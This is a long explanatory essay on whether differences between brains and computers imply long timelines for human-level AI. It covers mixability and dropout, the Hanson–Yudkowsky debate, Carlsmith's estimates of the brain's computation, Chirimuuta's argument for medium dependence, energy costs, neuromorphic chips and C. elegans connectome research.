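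Mixability theory holds that under sex, selection favours "mixable" gene variants, which do fairly well in many combinations. Suppose one variant has a fitness of 1.05 with its best partner but 0.95 with each of two others, while a second variant has a fitness of 1.01 with all three. Without sex, the combination with a fitness of 1.05 wins, because offspring inherit it intact. With sex, each variant is repeatedly combined with new partners. If the three partners are equally common, the first variant averages about 0.98 and the second 1.01, so the second spreads.

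An animal's success therefore provides information about combinations of genes that don't exist yet. In *The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution*, Vasylenko, Feldman and Livnat (2020) simulated 2,000 individuals with 16 genes, each of which came in two variants. About 4 per cent of the 65,536 possible combinations appeared in a generation. When one variant was about 1 per cent better than the other across all combinations, it became more common in 58 per cent of trials, slightly more often than chance. When the difference was 8 per cent or more and the random variation in who reproduces was removed, the better variant did so in 98 to 100 per cent of trials.

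Vasylenko and colleagues add that the theory helped to motivate dropout, a training technique behind the rapid progress of deep learning in 2012. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, introduced it that year with his students. In the standard version, the computer switches off a random half of the units in a layer each time it processes a training example. Because any particular unit is often missing, the others cannot rely on it and have to learn something useful in many combinations. After training, the computer switches on all the units and scales down their outputs to compensate. Dropout reduces a network's tendency to memorise its training examples instead of learning patterns that also apply to new ones.

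Engineers have also copied sex more directly. In the 1970s, John Holland proposed genetic algorithms, in which a computer keeps a population of candidate solutions, mutates them, and mixes parts of the better ones. Livnat and Papadimitriou report a general impression that these algorithms work much worse in practice than simpler methods that change one solution at a time. They suggest this is because an engineer usually wants one outstanding solution, while sex tends to produce a good population. The solutions to many problems also don't divide neatly into genes. If two delivery routes each visit every town once, a route made from half of each will probably miss some towns and visit others twice.

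Engineers have tried combining innovations the way sexual reproduction does, and they generally get better results from other methods. So their doing without it doesn't imply that they are missing something essential.

### How engineers combine improvements

Engineers can choose which innovations to combine, whereas in evolution the combination can depend on which organisms happen to mate. AlphaGo, for example, combined neural networks with a method of searching through possible moves, two techniques from separate lines of research. If a combination made the program worse, its developers could return to an earlier version, but evolution can't retrieve a design after every copy of it has died out.

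Genes also rarely cross from one species to another. A reply to Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008), apparently by Hanson, points out that when the ancestors of humans acquired better brains, chimpanzees had no way to obtain the improvement, which could spread only as humans spread. But new ideas also spread among humans by imitation and communication, although different languages and technical standards slow them down.

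In the essay, Yudkowsky imagines two observers who have watched life evolve but have never seen intelligence. One predicts that many brains, building on each other's ideas, will design complex machines within centuries. The other finds this absurd, because everything known about such design shows that it takes millions of years. The sceptic reasons much like the reader of 2008, and this reasoning fails because language changed how improvements accumulate. Yudkowsky conceded that this is only an analogy and proves nothing about AI. It does show that a long record of slow progress under one method is poor evidence about how fast another will be.

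Software is especially easy to share. Other people must understand and rebuild an idea described in a paper, but they can run published code within minutes. A researcher can start from a network that somebody else spent months training and improve it for a new task. Companies do keep their best methods secret, and improvements that work separately may clash when combined. But a species recombines its genes only once per generation, which in humans is about 25 years.

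### Sharing what a network has learned

Trained networks have a further advantage over genes and human students, because many copies of a network can share what each one learns. Since 2023, Hinton has argued in talks that this is part of why digital systems may be a better form of intelligence than brains. Every copy has the same connection strengths, or weights, so a change that one copy learns also works in all the others.

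Engineers use this whenever they train a large network on many chips. Each of *k* copies reads different text and calculates how its weights should change. The system averages the results and gives every copy the same update:

new *w* = old *w* − *η* × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₖ) / *k*

Here *g*₁ is the slope the first copy computed, and *η* is again the step size. After the update the copies are still identical, and each has learned from text that only the others processed. A thousand copies learn less than a thousand times as fast as one, because beyond some number they mostly compute the same slopes.

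People can't do this, because no two brains are wired alike. One person's synapse strengths would be useless to another person, even if someone could measure them. Hinton therefore compares human teaching to distillation, a technique in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs. The teacher produces sentences, and the student adjusts her brain until she could have produced similar ones.

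A 20-word sentence contains at most about 430 bits, at 16 bits per token. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, or 15 billion times as much. This ratio exaggerates the advantage of copying weights over communicating in words, since many of the bits in the weights are redundant and a good sentence can save a student months of work. But a company can run copies of a trained network on all the chips it has without training each copy, whereas a school has to teach each new pupil to read from the beginning.

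Merging networks that have trained separately is harder. Suppose one network's first unit responds to whiskers and its second to wheels, and another network has the same two units in the opposite order. Both networks can tell cats from cars. If an engineer averages their weights position by position, each unit in the merged network responds equally to whiskers and wheels, so the network can no longer tell cats from cars. Averaging works much better for networks that started as copies of the same pretrained network, because their units usually still match. Sexual reproduction has a similar limit, since recombination works only between animals whose genes line up.

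Copying a network also spreads only what that network has already learned. The copies share its weaknesses and lack the varied educations that may lead people to different solutions. This lack of variety may matter more for discovering new ideas than for accumulating skill.

With these reservations, the third difference on the reader's list seems to be a reason to expect faster progress, because engineers can deliberately combine improvements from any source and copy the result exactly. A stronger argument for long timelines would be that human-level machine intelligence requires a very large number of improvements.

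### Hanson's case for many small innovations

Hanson made this argument in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He thought experienced AI researchers were pessimistic mainly because they had seen how slowly small innovations came and believed they needed many more. Human behaviour might depend on a few big innovations and a great many small ones. Researchers might already have all the big ones and still be far from their goal because they lack enough of the small ones.

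Yudkowsky replied that humans suddenly gained an enormous advantage over other animals, and that their brains were never selected for inventing guns or space shuttles. If intelligence were only many small tricks, he argued, each of these inventions should have needed its own slow evolution. Hanson could accept part of this, because he granted that our immediate ancestors had lacked at least one big innovation. Adding it to a large stock of small innovations could have had a sudden effect, and engineers might have the big innovation without the small ones.

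The time needed to find the small innovations depends on how many there are and how fast people find them. Suppose human-level AI needs 10,000 more and researchers find 100 a year. At a constant rate, that takes a century. If the rate doubles every five years, it takes about 20 years. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to count the innovations that remain. But the example shows that Hanson's view implies a long timeline only if the rate of discovery stays low.

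Sharing also helps most when progress comes from many small improvements, as Hanson describes. In MacKay's model, recombination is so powerful because fitness depends on many small contributions that different animals can supply. Likewise, thousands of engineers can each contribute a small improvement to the same system. If AI instead depends on one deep insight, pooling small improvements may not help much.

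Language models give each side some support. A single training method has produced systems that translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems, so these abilities did not each need a separate invention. This counts against the strongest version of Hanson's view. But the method has improved through many changes to data, chips, network layouts and training procedures, which is how he expected progress to happen.

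### AI systems that help to build AI

Discovery could also speed up because AI systems do some of the research. Developers already use AI models to write and test code, for example. A company's own figures for AI's share of its research deserve caution, because the company has a commercial interest in showing that its models are capable.

AI's share of research work can rise a lot while research speeds up only a little. Suppose research consists of equally long tasks that people do one after another, and AI reduces the time for a quarter of them (an invented figure) to zero. The other three quarters take as long as before, so research goes 1/0.75, or about 1.33, times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to eliminate half of the original working time. The true effect could be smaller, because people still have to supervise the AI and wait for chips to run experiments. It could also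 be larger if AI makes it worthwhile to try ideas that researchers had no time for.

Faster research could produce better AI, which would speed up research again. Whether this feedback loop accelerates depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. If a 10 per cent improvement leads to a further 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, the total levels off at about 20 per cent. If 10 per cent leads to 12 per cent, and that to more than 14 per cent, progress accelerates until something else limits it, such as the supply of chips. The share of research that AI leads doesn't distinguish between these cases, because it can keep rising even when each improvement contributes less than the last.

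## Neurons and digital circuits

The fourth difference on the 2008 reader's list is that neurons are messy and partly analog, while computers consist of digital circuits. Chips do the computing in a machine, as neurons do in a person, so the supply of chips could limit AI research. If silicon needs vastly more energy or equipment than nerve tissue to do the same work, AI might be slow to achieve however well engineers design it.

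How much more power silicon needs than the brain depends on how much computation the brain does. Carlsmith (2020) estimated this for Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, after consulting more than 30 experts. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2026) argues from the brain's efficiency that digital machines cannot feasibly reproduce human thought. Most of the brain figures in the table below come from these two works. The table's example of an AI chip is Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024. Nvidia rates it at about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, with a power draw of about 1,000 watts.

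| Property | Brain | Digital chip | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling speed | A neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, and a few hundred times at most | About 2 billion clock cycles a second | Carlsmith |
| Precision | About 5 to 7 bits for a synapse's strength or a neuron's voltage | Usually 8, 16 or 32 bits, as the engineer chooses | Carlsmith |
| Energy | About 17 watts for the whole brain | About 1,000 watts for one B200, and 2 million for a large computing cluster | Chirimuuta; Nvidia |
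| Number of elements | 86 billion neurons, with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses | 208 billion transistors in one B200 | Carlsmith; Nvidia |
| Fault tolerance | Works even though many synapses often fail to pass on a pulse | Ignores small changes in voltage, but one wrong bit can ruin a result | Carlsmith; Chirimuuta |
| Ease of copying | Nobody can record from all the synapses of even one neuron at once | Software runs unchanged on any compatible machine | Carlsmith; Chirimuuta |

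The clearest advantage of chips over brains is speed. The fastest nerve fibres carry pulses at about 100 metres per second, so a pulse takes at least a thousandth of a second to travel 10 centimetres. An electrical signal in a cable covers that distance in less than a billionth of a second. As von Neumann saw, the brain makes up for its slow parts by using huge numbers of them at once. Counts of transistors and synapses are harder to compare, because a transistor only switches on and off, while a synapse also stores and adjusts the strength of a connection.

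### At a synapse and in a logic gate

A pulse that reaches a synapse opens channels that let calcium into the end of the nerve fibre, and the calcium can trigger the release of transmitter. The transmitter binds to receptors on the next neuron, which open other channels that let charged atoms through, and this flow shifts the neuron's voltage. The expected size of the shift is the synapse's weight, which changes with the recent activity of both neurons. The actual shift also depends heavily on chance, because a pulse releases a packet of transmitter less than one time in ten at some release sites and more than nine times in ten at others.

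A logic gate uses transistors to connect its output to either a high or a low voltage. In a NAND gate, two transistors in a row lead from the output to the low voltage. Both conduct only if both inputs are high, which makes the output 0. If either input is low, a different transistor connects the output to the high voltage, which makes the output 1. Adding two more transistors to reverse the output turns the NAND gate into an AND gate.

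A gate also restores signals that have weakened. If an input has dropped from 1 volt to 0.9, the gate still sends out a full-strength signal, which removes the error before it can grow from gate to gate. A neuron's pulses have a similar advantage because each one is all or nothing, but the small voltage shifts that the neuron adds up before it fires lack this protection.

A digital computer can imitate a varying voltage by storing it as a number at regular intervals. With *n* bits it can distinguish 2ⁿ levels. If the voltage varies over a range of 100 millivolts, 7 bits give 128 levels less than a millivolt apart, and each further bit halves the gap. Extra precision is not useful once the gaps are smaller than the neuron's random fluctuations. Carlsmith cites one estimate of 6 to 7 bits for a neuron's voltage and another of at least 4.7 bits, or about 26 distinguishable strengths, for a synapse.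 He guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough.

A digital circuit needs many switches to imitate what a single physical process does in a neuron. Charges that flow into a cell add up by themselves, whereas a standard circuit for adding two 8-bit numbers needs a couple of hundred transistors. Chirimuuta explains the trade-off by imagining a forearm as a signalling device. If only "up" and "down" count, the arm conveys one bit. If an observer can tell sixteen angles apart, it conveys four bits, but a slight tremor may now change the message. Analog devices can therefore do more with the same parts and energy, but engineers use digital ones to get reliable precision.

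The choice of time intervals matters even more. A program that updates 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses every millisecond performs 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, even though most synapses are idle. One that updates a synapse only when a pulse arrives performs about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵.

No digital approximation would reproduce a particular brain's activity pulse for pulse. When Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman added one pulse to a large simulated network, its whole pattern of firing changed within half a second. Real brains are full of random disturbances of this size, yet people can still do arithmetic, so a program with the same abilities wouldn't need to get every pulse right. Turing made a similar point about the differential analyser.

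### An estimate of the brain's computation

Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any intellectual task that a human brain can do. His main method was to count the signals that pass between neurons and estimate how much arithmetic would reproduce the effect of each:

synapses × pulses per synapse per second × FLOP per pulse

He used a firing rate of 0.1 to 1 pulses per second, although several earlier estimates had assumed about 100. According to one analysis he cites, an average of just 1.8 pulses per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

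His low figure for the arithmetic is 1 FLOP per pulse. A pulse either arrives or does not, so a program can represent its arrival by adding the synapse's weight to the next neuron's voltage. His high figure is 100 FLOP. The effect of a real pulse rises and fades over some 20 milliseconds, which the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar thought would take at least 40 FLOP to reproduce, and Carlsmith wanted to leave room for details he might have missed. The results are:

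- low: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s
- high: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The program must also calculate when each neuron fires. The brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but a program may have to check each neuron every millisecond or more often, so this can take about as much computation as the synapses do. For 10¹¹ neurons, the simple curve used in artificial networks needs about 10¹³ FLOP/s when applied every 10 milliseconds. A more realistic model by Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP per millisecond for each neuron, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for all of them. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for how charged atoms cross the membrane, takes 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond for each neuron, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for all of them. Carlsmith thinks this last model is more detailed than necessary. He also thinks it plausible that the same overall range covers the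 computation needed for the changes in synapses by which the brain learns.

Physics sets a very rough upper limit on how much computation a brain can do. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. A brain that runs on 17 watts can therefore erase at most about 6 × 10²¹ bits per second. Carlsmith does not consider such arguments conclusive, but they are one reason he doubts the highest estimates.

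He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹, a million times as much, is needed. Neuroscientists don't agree on which details of a neuron matter. He found that their answers often depended on whether they assumed a simple model until evidence showed that it failed, or assumed that every detail mattered until somebody showed otherwise.

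Carlsmith's question also differs from asking for the minimum computation needed. He compares his task to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge nearby is made of steel. By studying the steel bridge, you might learn that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not whether a better design would need only half as many. Having enough bricks also doesn't mean you know how to build the bridge. Carlsmith warns that the right software may be very hard to create, so his estimate is not a forecast of when human-level machine intelligence will arrive.

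### A deep network for one neuron

A study of a single type of cell suggests a much higher figure. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) used a detailed computer model of a large neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, because nobody can control all the inputs of a living neuron. They sent the model random patterns of pulses and trained networks to imitate it by predicting its voltage and when it fired, millisecond by millisecond.

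A network of seven layers, each with 128 units, did this accurately and accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in voltage. *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' institute, the Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Brain Sciences (ELSC), puts the requirement at around 600 to 900 artificial units for one neuron. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, whose effect depends on the neuron's voltage. When the researchers removed these receptors from the model, a network with a single layer of 128 units between its input and output was enough.

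The seven-layer network needs a great deal of arithmetic. Its first layer combines 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps in each of 128 units:

1,278 × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million multiplications per millisecond

The other six layers need 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 multiplications, or about 3.4 million. Each multiplication comes with an addition, so the total is about 18 million FLOP per millisecond, or roughly 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For 10¹¹ neurons, that is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, two million times Carlsmith's best guess.

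This is probably too high. Beniaguev and colleagues think a smaller network might be enough, and they published their data so that others could look for one. They also required the network to predict individual pulses, whereas in much of the brain only the average firing rate may matter. Their summary for ELSC's *Paper of the month* (2021), written when the journal *Neuron* published the study, presents the network as a way to understand how a neuron turns its inputs into pulses. They were not trying to find out what AI needs.

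A system cannot necessarily do the work of whatever predicts it. Carlsmith points out that a hurricane cannot do a supercomputer's work, even though it may take a supercomputer to predict one. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested testing this directly by teaching one living neuron a task that such a network can learn, like recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that simple models leave out something important. Paul Christiano, who advised Carlsmith, was very sceptical that it would work.

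The branching shape of a neuron is a further reason to expect a lower figure. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs (1,000 FLOP) and passes the sum through one curve (10 FLOP), for a total of 1,010 FLOP. If instead each of ten branches adds 100 inputs and applies its own curve before the cell body combines the results, the neuron can do more interesting things, and the total rises only 11 per cent, to 1,120 FLOP. A neuron cannot have more such branches than it has inputs, so on these assumptions the total could rise at most about elevenfold. Dario Amodei, who also advised Carlsmith and later co-founded Anthropic, proposed this argument. It fails if the program has to recompute every branch each millisecond, including those that no pulse has reached.

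### The brain and a current chip

The next table shows how many B200 chips each estimate would require, running at their rated speed, and how much power the chips would draw.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | B200 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low | 10¹³ | 0.002 | 2 watts |
| Carlsmith, best guess | 10¹⁵ | 0.2 | 220 watts |
| Carlsmith, high | 10¹⁷ | 22 | 22 kilowatts |
| Beniaguev and colleagues, scaled up to the brain | 2 × 10²¹ | 440,000 | 440 megawatts |

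The chip would need about 13 times as much power as the brain on the best guess. It would be more efficient than the brain on the low estimate, and about 26 million times less efficient on the scaled-up figure. Any comparison of the efficiency of silicon and nerve tissue depends on an assumption about how much of what neurons do is necessary for thought.

Programs rarely reach a chip's rated speed, and simulating a brain also requires memory. At one byte each, the weights of 10¹⁴ synapses take up 100 terabytes. A B200 holds less than 200 gigabytes, so storing them would take at least 500 chips, even if a quarter of one chip could do the arithmetic. Izhikevich could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights in his simulation, so his program had to regenerate the connections at every step. Using the 500 chips for many tasks at once with the same weights would lower the cost per task,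 since they could do the arithmetic for more than 2,000 brains at the best guess.

### Impossible, too expensive, or only different

People who say that silicon is the wrong material for thought may mean any of these:

- Silicon cannot think.
- Silicon can think, but only at an impractical cost.
- Silicon can think at a reasonable cost, but needs a different design from the brain's.

If intellectual work requires a kind of thinking that silicon cannot do, then human-level machine intelligence on silicon is impossible, however long people work on it. Carlsmith assumes that a powerful enough computer could perform any intellectual task that a brain can. He notes that most scientists share this assumption, though a few philosophers and physicists reject it.

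If silicon only needs a different design, the difference in material need not delay human-level AI. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that AI could surpass people even if some feature of biological reasoning proved very hard to build. They give the example of Deep Blue, a chess computer that, like the Go programs, won without playing the way people do.

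The claim about cost is the most relevant to timelines, because a cost that is too high now can become acceptable later. Kevin Kelly argued for it in *The AI Cargo Cult* (WIRED, 2017). He pointed out that a general-purpose computer can carry out any computation only if it has unlimited memory and time, and no real machine has either. Two systems with very different parts will therefore not be equivalent "in real time". He concluded that a very human-like thought process has to run on something very like human tissue. Growing such tissue would be hugely expensive, he argued, and the closer it came to a real brain, the more sensible it would be to spend nine months having a baby instead.

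Kelly's point about time is correct, but his conclusion does not follow from it. An ordinary laptop can run games written for 1980s consoles at full speed, even though its processor has a quite different design, because it is so much faster that it can spend most of its computation on translation and still keep up. Whether chips are fast enough to imitate a brain likewise depends on how much computation the imitation takes, and Kelly gave no figures.

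His argument is about human-like cognition, and he did not claim that machines would be less capable than people. He expected silicon to produce "unhuman-like minds", and thought their different ways of thinking would be their main benefit.

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly, accepts that emulating a particular brain with all its noise and redundancy would probably be inefficient. But it argues that an exact copy is unnecessary, because an AI system only has to predict and influence the world, which silicon might do efficiently in its own way. It adds that many limits on human intelligence come from biology. For instance, smaller, more tightly packed neurons seem to help with complex information, but human neurons are already almost as small as they can get without firing at random.

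The reply is more convincing about whether silicon can match people than about when. It gave no estimate of how much computation a machine would need to think in a way suited to silicon, and there was little evidence on this in 2017. Even by the reply's account, brains still had strong advantages in many basic tasks because they do so much at once, and matching this on better hardware might or might not take more than a few decades. Someone who expected human-level machine intelligence to take a long time could have agreed with nearly all of the reply.

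### Practical medium independence

Chirimuuta offers a more careful version of the argument about cost. It begins with medium independence, the property of a computation that can run on different materials without losing what matters. In Morse code, for example, only the difference between short and long signals matters, so flashes of light, sounds and marks on paper all work.

She thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to whether a computation could run on another material in principle. Charles Babbage's mechanical computer could in principle run a word processor, but nobody could build one that was big and fast enough. She therefore defines a system's abilities as *practically* medium independent if there is a formal description of the system that meets two conditions:

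1. People could feasibly implement it in a fundamentally different material, with resources they can reasonably expect to have.
2. It is rich enough to account for all the abilities that observers have found in the system.

She argues that no description of the brain is both practical to run on a computer and able to reproduce all the brain's abilities. Artificial neural networks run on chips, but they leave out the brain's chemistry and reproduce only some of its abilities. For example, they learn at very different rates from animals, whose learning depends on that chemistry. A simulation of every relevant molecule might reproduce all the abilities, but would need too much computing power to run.

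Evolution supplies the reason for expecting this. Her argument can be put in five steps:

1. Brains evolved under strict limits on energy and materials.
2. The cheapest way to process information is to exploit whatever properties a material already has. Much of the brain's signalling uses cheap local chemical reactions, for instance, and it saves the more expensive electrical pulses for fast messages over long distances.
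3. A system that exploits many properties of its material has no simple description that captures everything it can do.
4. Only a simple description could feasibly run on digital hardware.
5. So human-like artificial general intelligence on digital hardware is not feasible.

The move from the second step to the third is the weakest. A physical process can be an efficient way to get a result without being the only way. Carlsmith describes a neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions. Researchers think the physics of its branches and cell body carries out a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition, and a program could do the same calculations directly. The locust's method is probably efficient and certainly depends on its material, but a simple description may still capture what it achieves.

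A group of about 30 neurons controls the stomach muscles of crabs and their relatives. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell part of this circuit, and found that very different synapse strengths and cell properties could produce nearly the same rhythm. This also suggests that a model doesn't have to match every biological detail. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith that its physical details help it to change smoothly between rhythms, which most computer models can't do. So some of the details that a simple model leaves out do affect behaviour, and Chirimuuta could reasonably reply that the human cortex is likely to have many more of them than this circuit.

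Chirimuuta does not say how much computing power including the chemistry would take, and suggests that others estimate it. Carlsmith reports one rough attempt by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who estimated that simulating the brain's metabolism would take 10²⁵ FLOP/s and simulating the random behaviour of single molecules would take 10⁴³ FLOP/s. At 10²⁵ FLOP/s, the simulation would need about two billion B200 chips and 2.2 terawatts, more than half of the world's average electricity output. If human thought depends on that much detail, Chirimuuta is right that it will not run on digital chips any time soon.

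The power comparison she quotes at the start of the paper is weaker evidence. In it, the brain uses 17 watts and a large computing cluster uses about 2 megawatts, a difference given as up to six orders of magnitude. The ratio is actually about 120,000, or five orders of magnitude, and a cluster that size usually does far more than one person's work.

Her conclusion also applies only to human-like intelligence, by which she means the intelligence of a machine that has all human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, because it approximates the way the brain works. She doesn't rule out that neural networks have, or will have, an "alien" form of intelligence. Such a network could still reach human-level performance, and her argument gives no reason to expect that to take a long time.

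### Whether inefficiency causes delay

A machine can be inefficient and still be cheap to use. Suppose a person takes eight hours to write a technical report. At 17 watts, her brain uses 0.14 kilowatt-hours, and her whole body uses about 0.7, since the brain accounts for about a fifth of the body's energy use at rest. Suppose an AI system writes an equally good report in one hour on eight B200 chips, which draw 12 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. It uses 12 kilowatt-hours, nearly 90 times as much as her brain.

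At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $1.20. Renting the chips might add $40. If the person earns $30 an hour, her report costs $240. These times and prices are invented, but electricity is so cheap compared with skilled labour that the result would hold even if they changed a lot. The hard part is building a system whose report is as good as hers.

The same prices show how inefficient a machine could be before its electricity cost too much. For $30 an hour, a company can buy 300 kilowatts, about 18,000 times the power of a brain. A machine that worked at human speed and needed Carlsmith's high figure of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would use $2.20 of electricity an hour. One that needed the 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s of the scaled-up single-neuron network would use $44,000 an hour, too much for almost any employer.

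In that last case, inefficiency would cause a long delay. Chips would have to become about 1,500 times as energy-efficient before powering the machine cost no more than employing the person. If their efficiency doubled every two and a half years, that would take about 26 years. Inefficiency is therefore a reason to expect a long timeline only if the necessary computation is near the top of the range, and the brain's low power use is not evidence that it is. These calculations cover only running a finished system, and training one takes far more computation.

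Inefficiency could limit how many AI systems people can run, even if it doesn't delay the first one. Ten million systems that each drew 12 kilowatts would need 120 gigawatts, the output of about 120 large nuclear reactors. Inefficiency is also a bigger problem for a robot that has to carry its own power. A 2-kilowatt-hour battery would run a single B200 for two hours if none of the energy went to moving the robot.

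### Neuromorphic hardware

Neuromorphic engineers try to reduce energy use by building hardware that copies features of the brain. Many of their chips run networks whose units send brief pulses, and a unit uses little energy when it isn't sending them. Many also keep memory next to the circuits that use it, because moving data between a separate memory and processor takes a lot of power. Most of the chips are still made of conventional silicon.

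One of the largest such machines is Hala Point, which Intel announced in 2024. It has up to 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses, and draws at most 2,600 watts. A machine of this type with as many neurons as a human brain would need about 190 kilowatts, or some 11,000 times the brain's power, and each neuron would have only about 110 connections, compared with thousands in the brain. The comparison is a little unfair because Hala Point can run its network faster than a brain does, but the hardware is still far less efficient than the brain.

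According to Chirimuuta, researchers have tried other materials because conventional hardware has failed to reach that efficiency. Some have built artificial synapses from membranes with channels like those in a neuron. Others use organic compounds, which can work at low power and may be cheap to print. But these devices tend to be slow and unreliable, vary from one to the next, and do not hold their stored values well.

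Chirimuuta expects human-like intelligence to require living cells, and writes that neuromorphic engineers have not yet explored living nerve tissue. Outside that field, the Australian company Cortical Labs reported in 2022 that neurons in a dish, connected to a computer through electrodes, had improved at the video game Pong. By then, programs running on conventional chips had been beating people at much harder games for years, and the leading AI systems of 2026 still run on such chips.

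## The overall design of the brain and whether builders must understand it

The last difference on the 2008 reader's list is layout, since most computers follow the von Neumann architecture and brains do not. The reader closed by remarking that nobody understood even a worm's brain, which suggests a further difficulty, that people may be unable to build a mind before they know how one works.

### Memory, processor and program

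In a von Neumann machine, even adding two numbers takes several trips between the memory and the processor. One instruction loads the first number, another loads the second, and others add them and store the sum at another address. The processor holds only a few values at a time, and everything else stays in memory until an instruction loads it.

A brain stores and processes information in the same tissue. The strength of a synapse is part of what the brain has learned, and the synapse applies that strength whenever a pulse arrives. Nothing has to fetch the strength from elsewhere first, so huge numbers of synapses can work at once.

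A neural network is a program, so its organisation need not match that of the machine that runs it. A single processor can work through the network's units one by one, storing the results until it has finished a layer. Apart from small rounding errors, the output is the same as if every unit had its own processor. Conversely, a person doing long division on paper follows stored instructions one after another, although her neurons work in parallel.

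Researchers move simulated nervous systems between different kinds of machines in the same way. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) describes work with Loihi 2, the neuromorphic chip inside Intel's Hala Point. The work draws on NeuroML, a neuron-description format that earlier simulations of the worm used on conventional computers.

The mismatch still slows conventional chips, because they have to move the weights from memory to the circuits that use them. To produce one token, a system running Llama 3.1 405B must read all 405 billion weights. At one byte each, they fit on four B200 chips, which can together read about 32 terabytes per second, so reading them takes about 13 milliseconds. The arithmetic, at two operations per weight, would take about 0.045 milliseconds at the chips' rated speed, so the arithmetic circuits are idle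 more than 99 per cent of the time.

Engineers recover much of this loss by serving many users at once, since the computer can read the weights once and produce a token for each user. With about 280 users, the arithmetic would take as long as the reading, if we ignore the memory needed for each user's own text.

Memory also limits simulations of brains much smaller than a human's. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a simplified mouse brain needs one to two terabytes of memory. A single recent chip could do the arithmetic, but storing the model would take four to seven of the largest chips the report mentions, and these would have to exchange signals constantly. Keeping memory separate from processing makes networks slower, more expensive and more energy-intensive to run, but does not prevent a computer from running them.

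### The worm and its wiring map

The nematode *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published its connectome, a complete map of the neurons in a nervous system and their connections. They cut worms into very thin slices and photographed the slices through an electron microscope. They then traced each neuron from one photograph to the next with coloured pens, because their computer, with 64 kilobytes of memory, was not powerful enough for the task. The project took 15 years and recorded about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells.

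When the reader mentioned the worm in 2008, its wiring map was 22 years old and nobody had used it to reproduce the animal's behaviour. Researchers lacked information that a wiring map does not contain. Computing power was not the main obstacle for long. Zanichelli and colleagues note that an ordinary modern computer can easily run a worm simulation.

A map of this kind shows that neuron A connects to neuron B, but not whether A excites B or inhibits it. If each of the 302 neurons could be of either type, there would be 2³⁰², or about 8 × 10⁹⁰, possible versions of the same map. Data on which transmitter each neuron releases rule out most of these, but a simulation also needs the strength and timing of each synapse and the electrical properties of each cell. Most of the worm's neurons send signals that vary by degrees rather than all-or-nothing pulses, and researchers have measured the relevant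 electrical currents in only a few of them. Two worms of the same age may also differ in as many as 40 to 50 per cent of their synaptic connections.

Some signals between neurons do not use the wiring. Neurons release neuropeptides, small molecules that drift to other cells and change how they behave, and the worm's genome encodes more than 300 of them. Andrew Leifer's group at Princeton measured the combined effect of signals sent through the wiring and outside it by stimulating neurons one at a time in 113 worms and recording how the others responded. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, neurons often responded even when no synapse linked them to the stimulated neuron, and a model based on the connectome could not reproduce the pattern of responses. In mutant worms that could not release neuropeptides normally, responses were weaker between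 pairs of neurons that probably communicate without a synapse.

Leifer's group later had more success with the same map. They trained a model on part of the recordings to predict the rest, and allowed signals in the model to travel only along the connections in the map. The model did well even for pairs of neurons with no direct link, because signals could take indirect routes. It did poorly when the researchers scrambled the map or removed the restriction. The wiring therefore carries a lot of information about how the worm's brain works, but people need recordings of living worms to use it.

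Those recordings are still scarce. Another team trained networks on the activity of 284 worms and could predict neural activity for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated from how quickly extra data reduced the error that predicting 180 steps would require data from about 8,400 worms. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* explains that a whole-worm model would also need several kinds of experiment on the same animal.

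### Simulated worms and flies

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produced a simulated worm that could crawl. In the version its developers described in 2018, the neurons sent signals to the body but received none from the senses. BAAIWorm added this sensory feedback. Its developers published it in December 2024, according to the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*. It simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in detail, together with 96 muscles and a soft body in fluid, and it zigzags towards food much as a real worm does.

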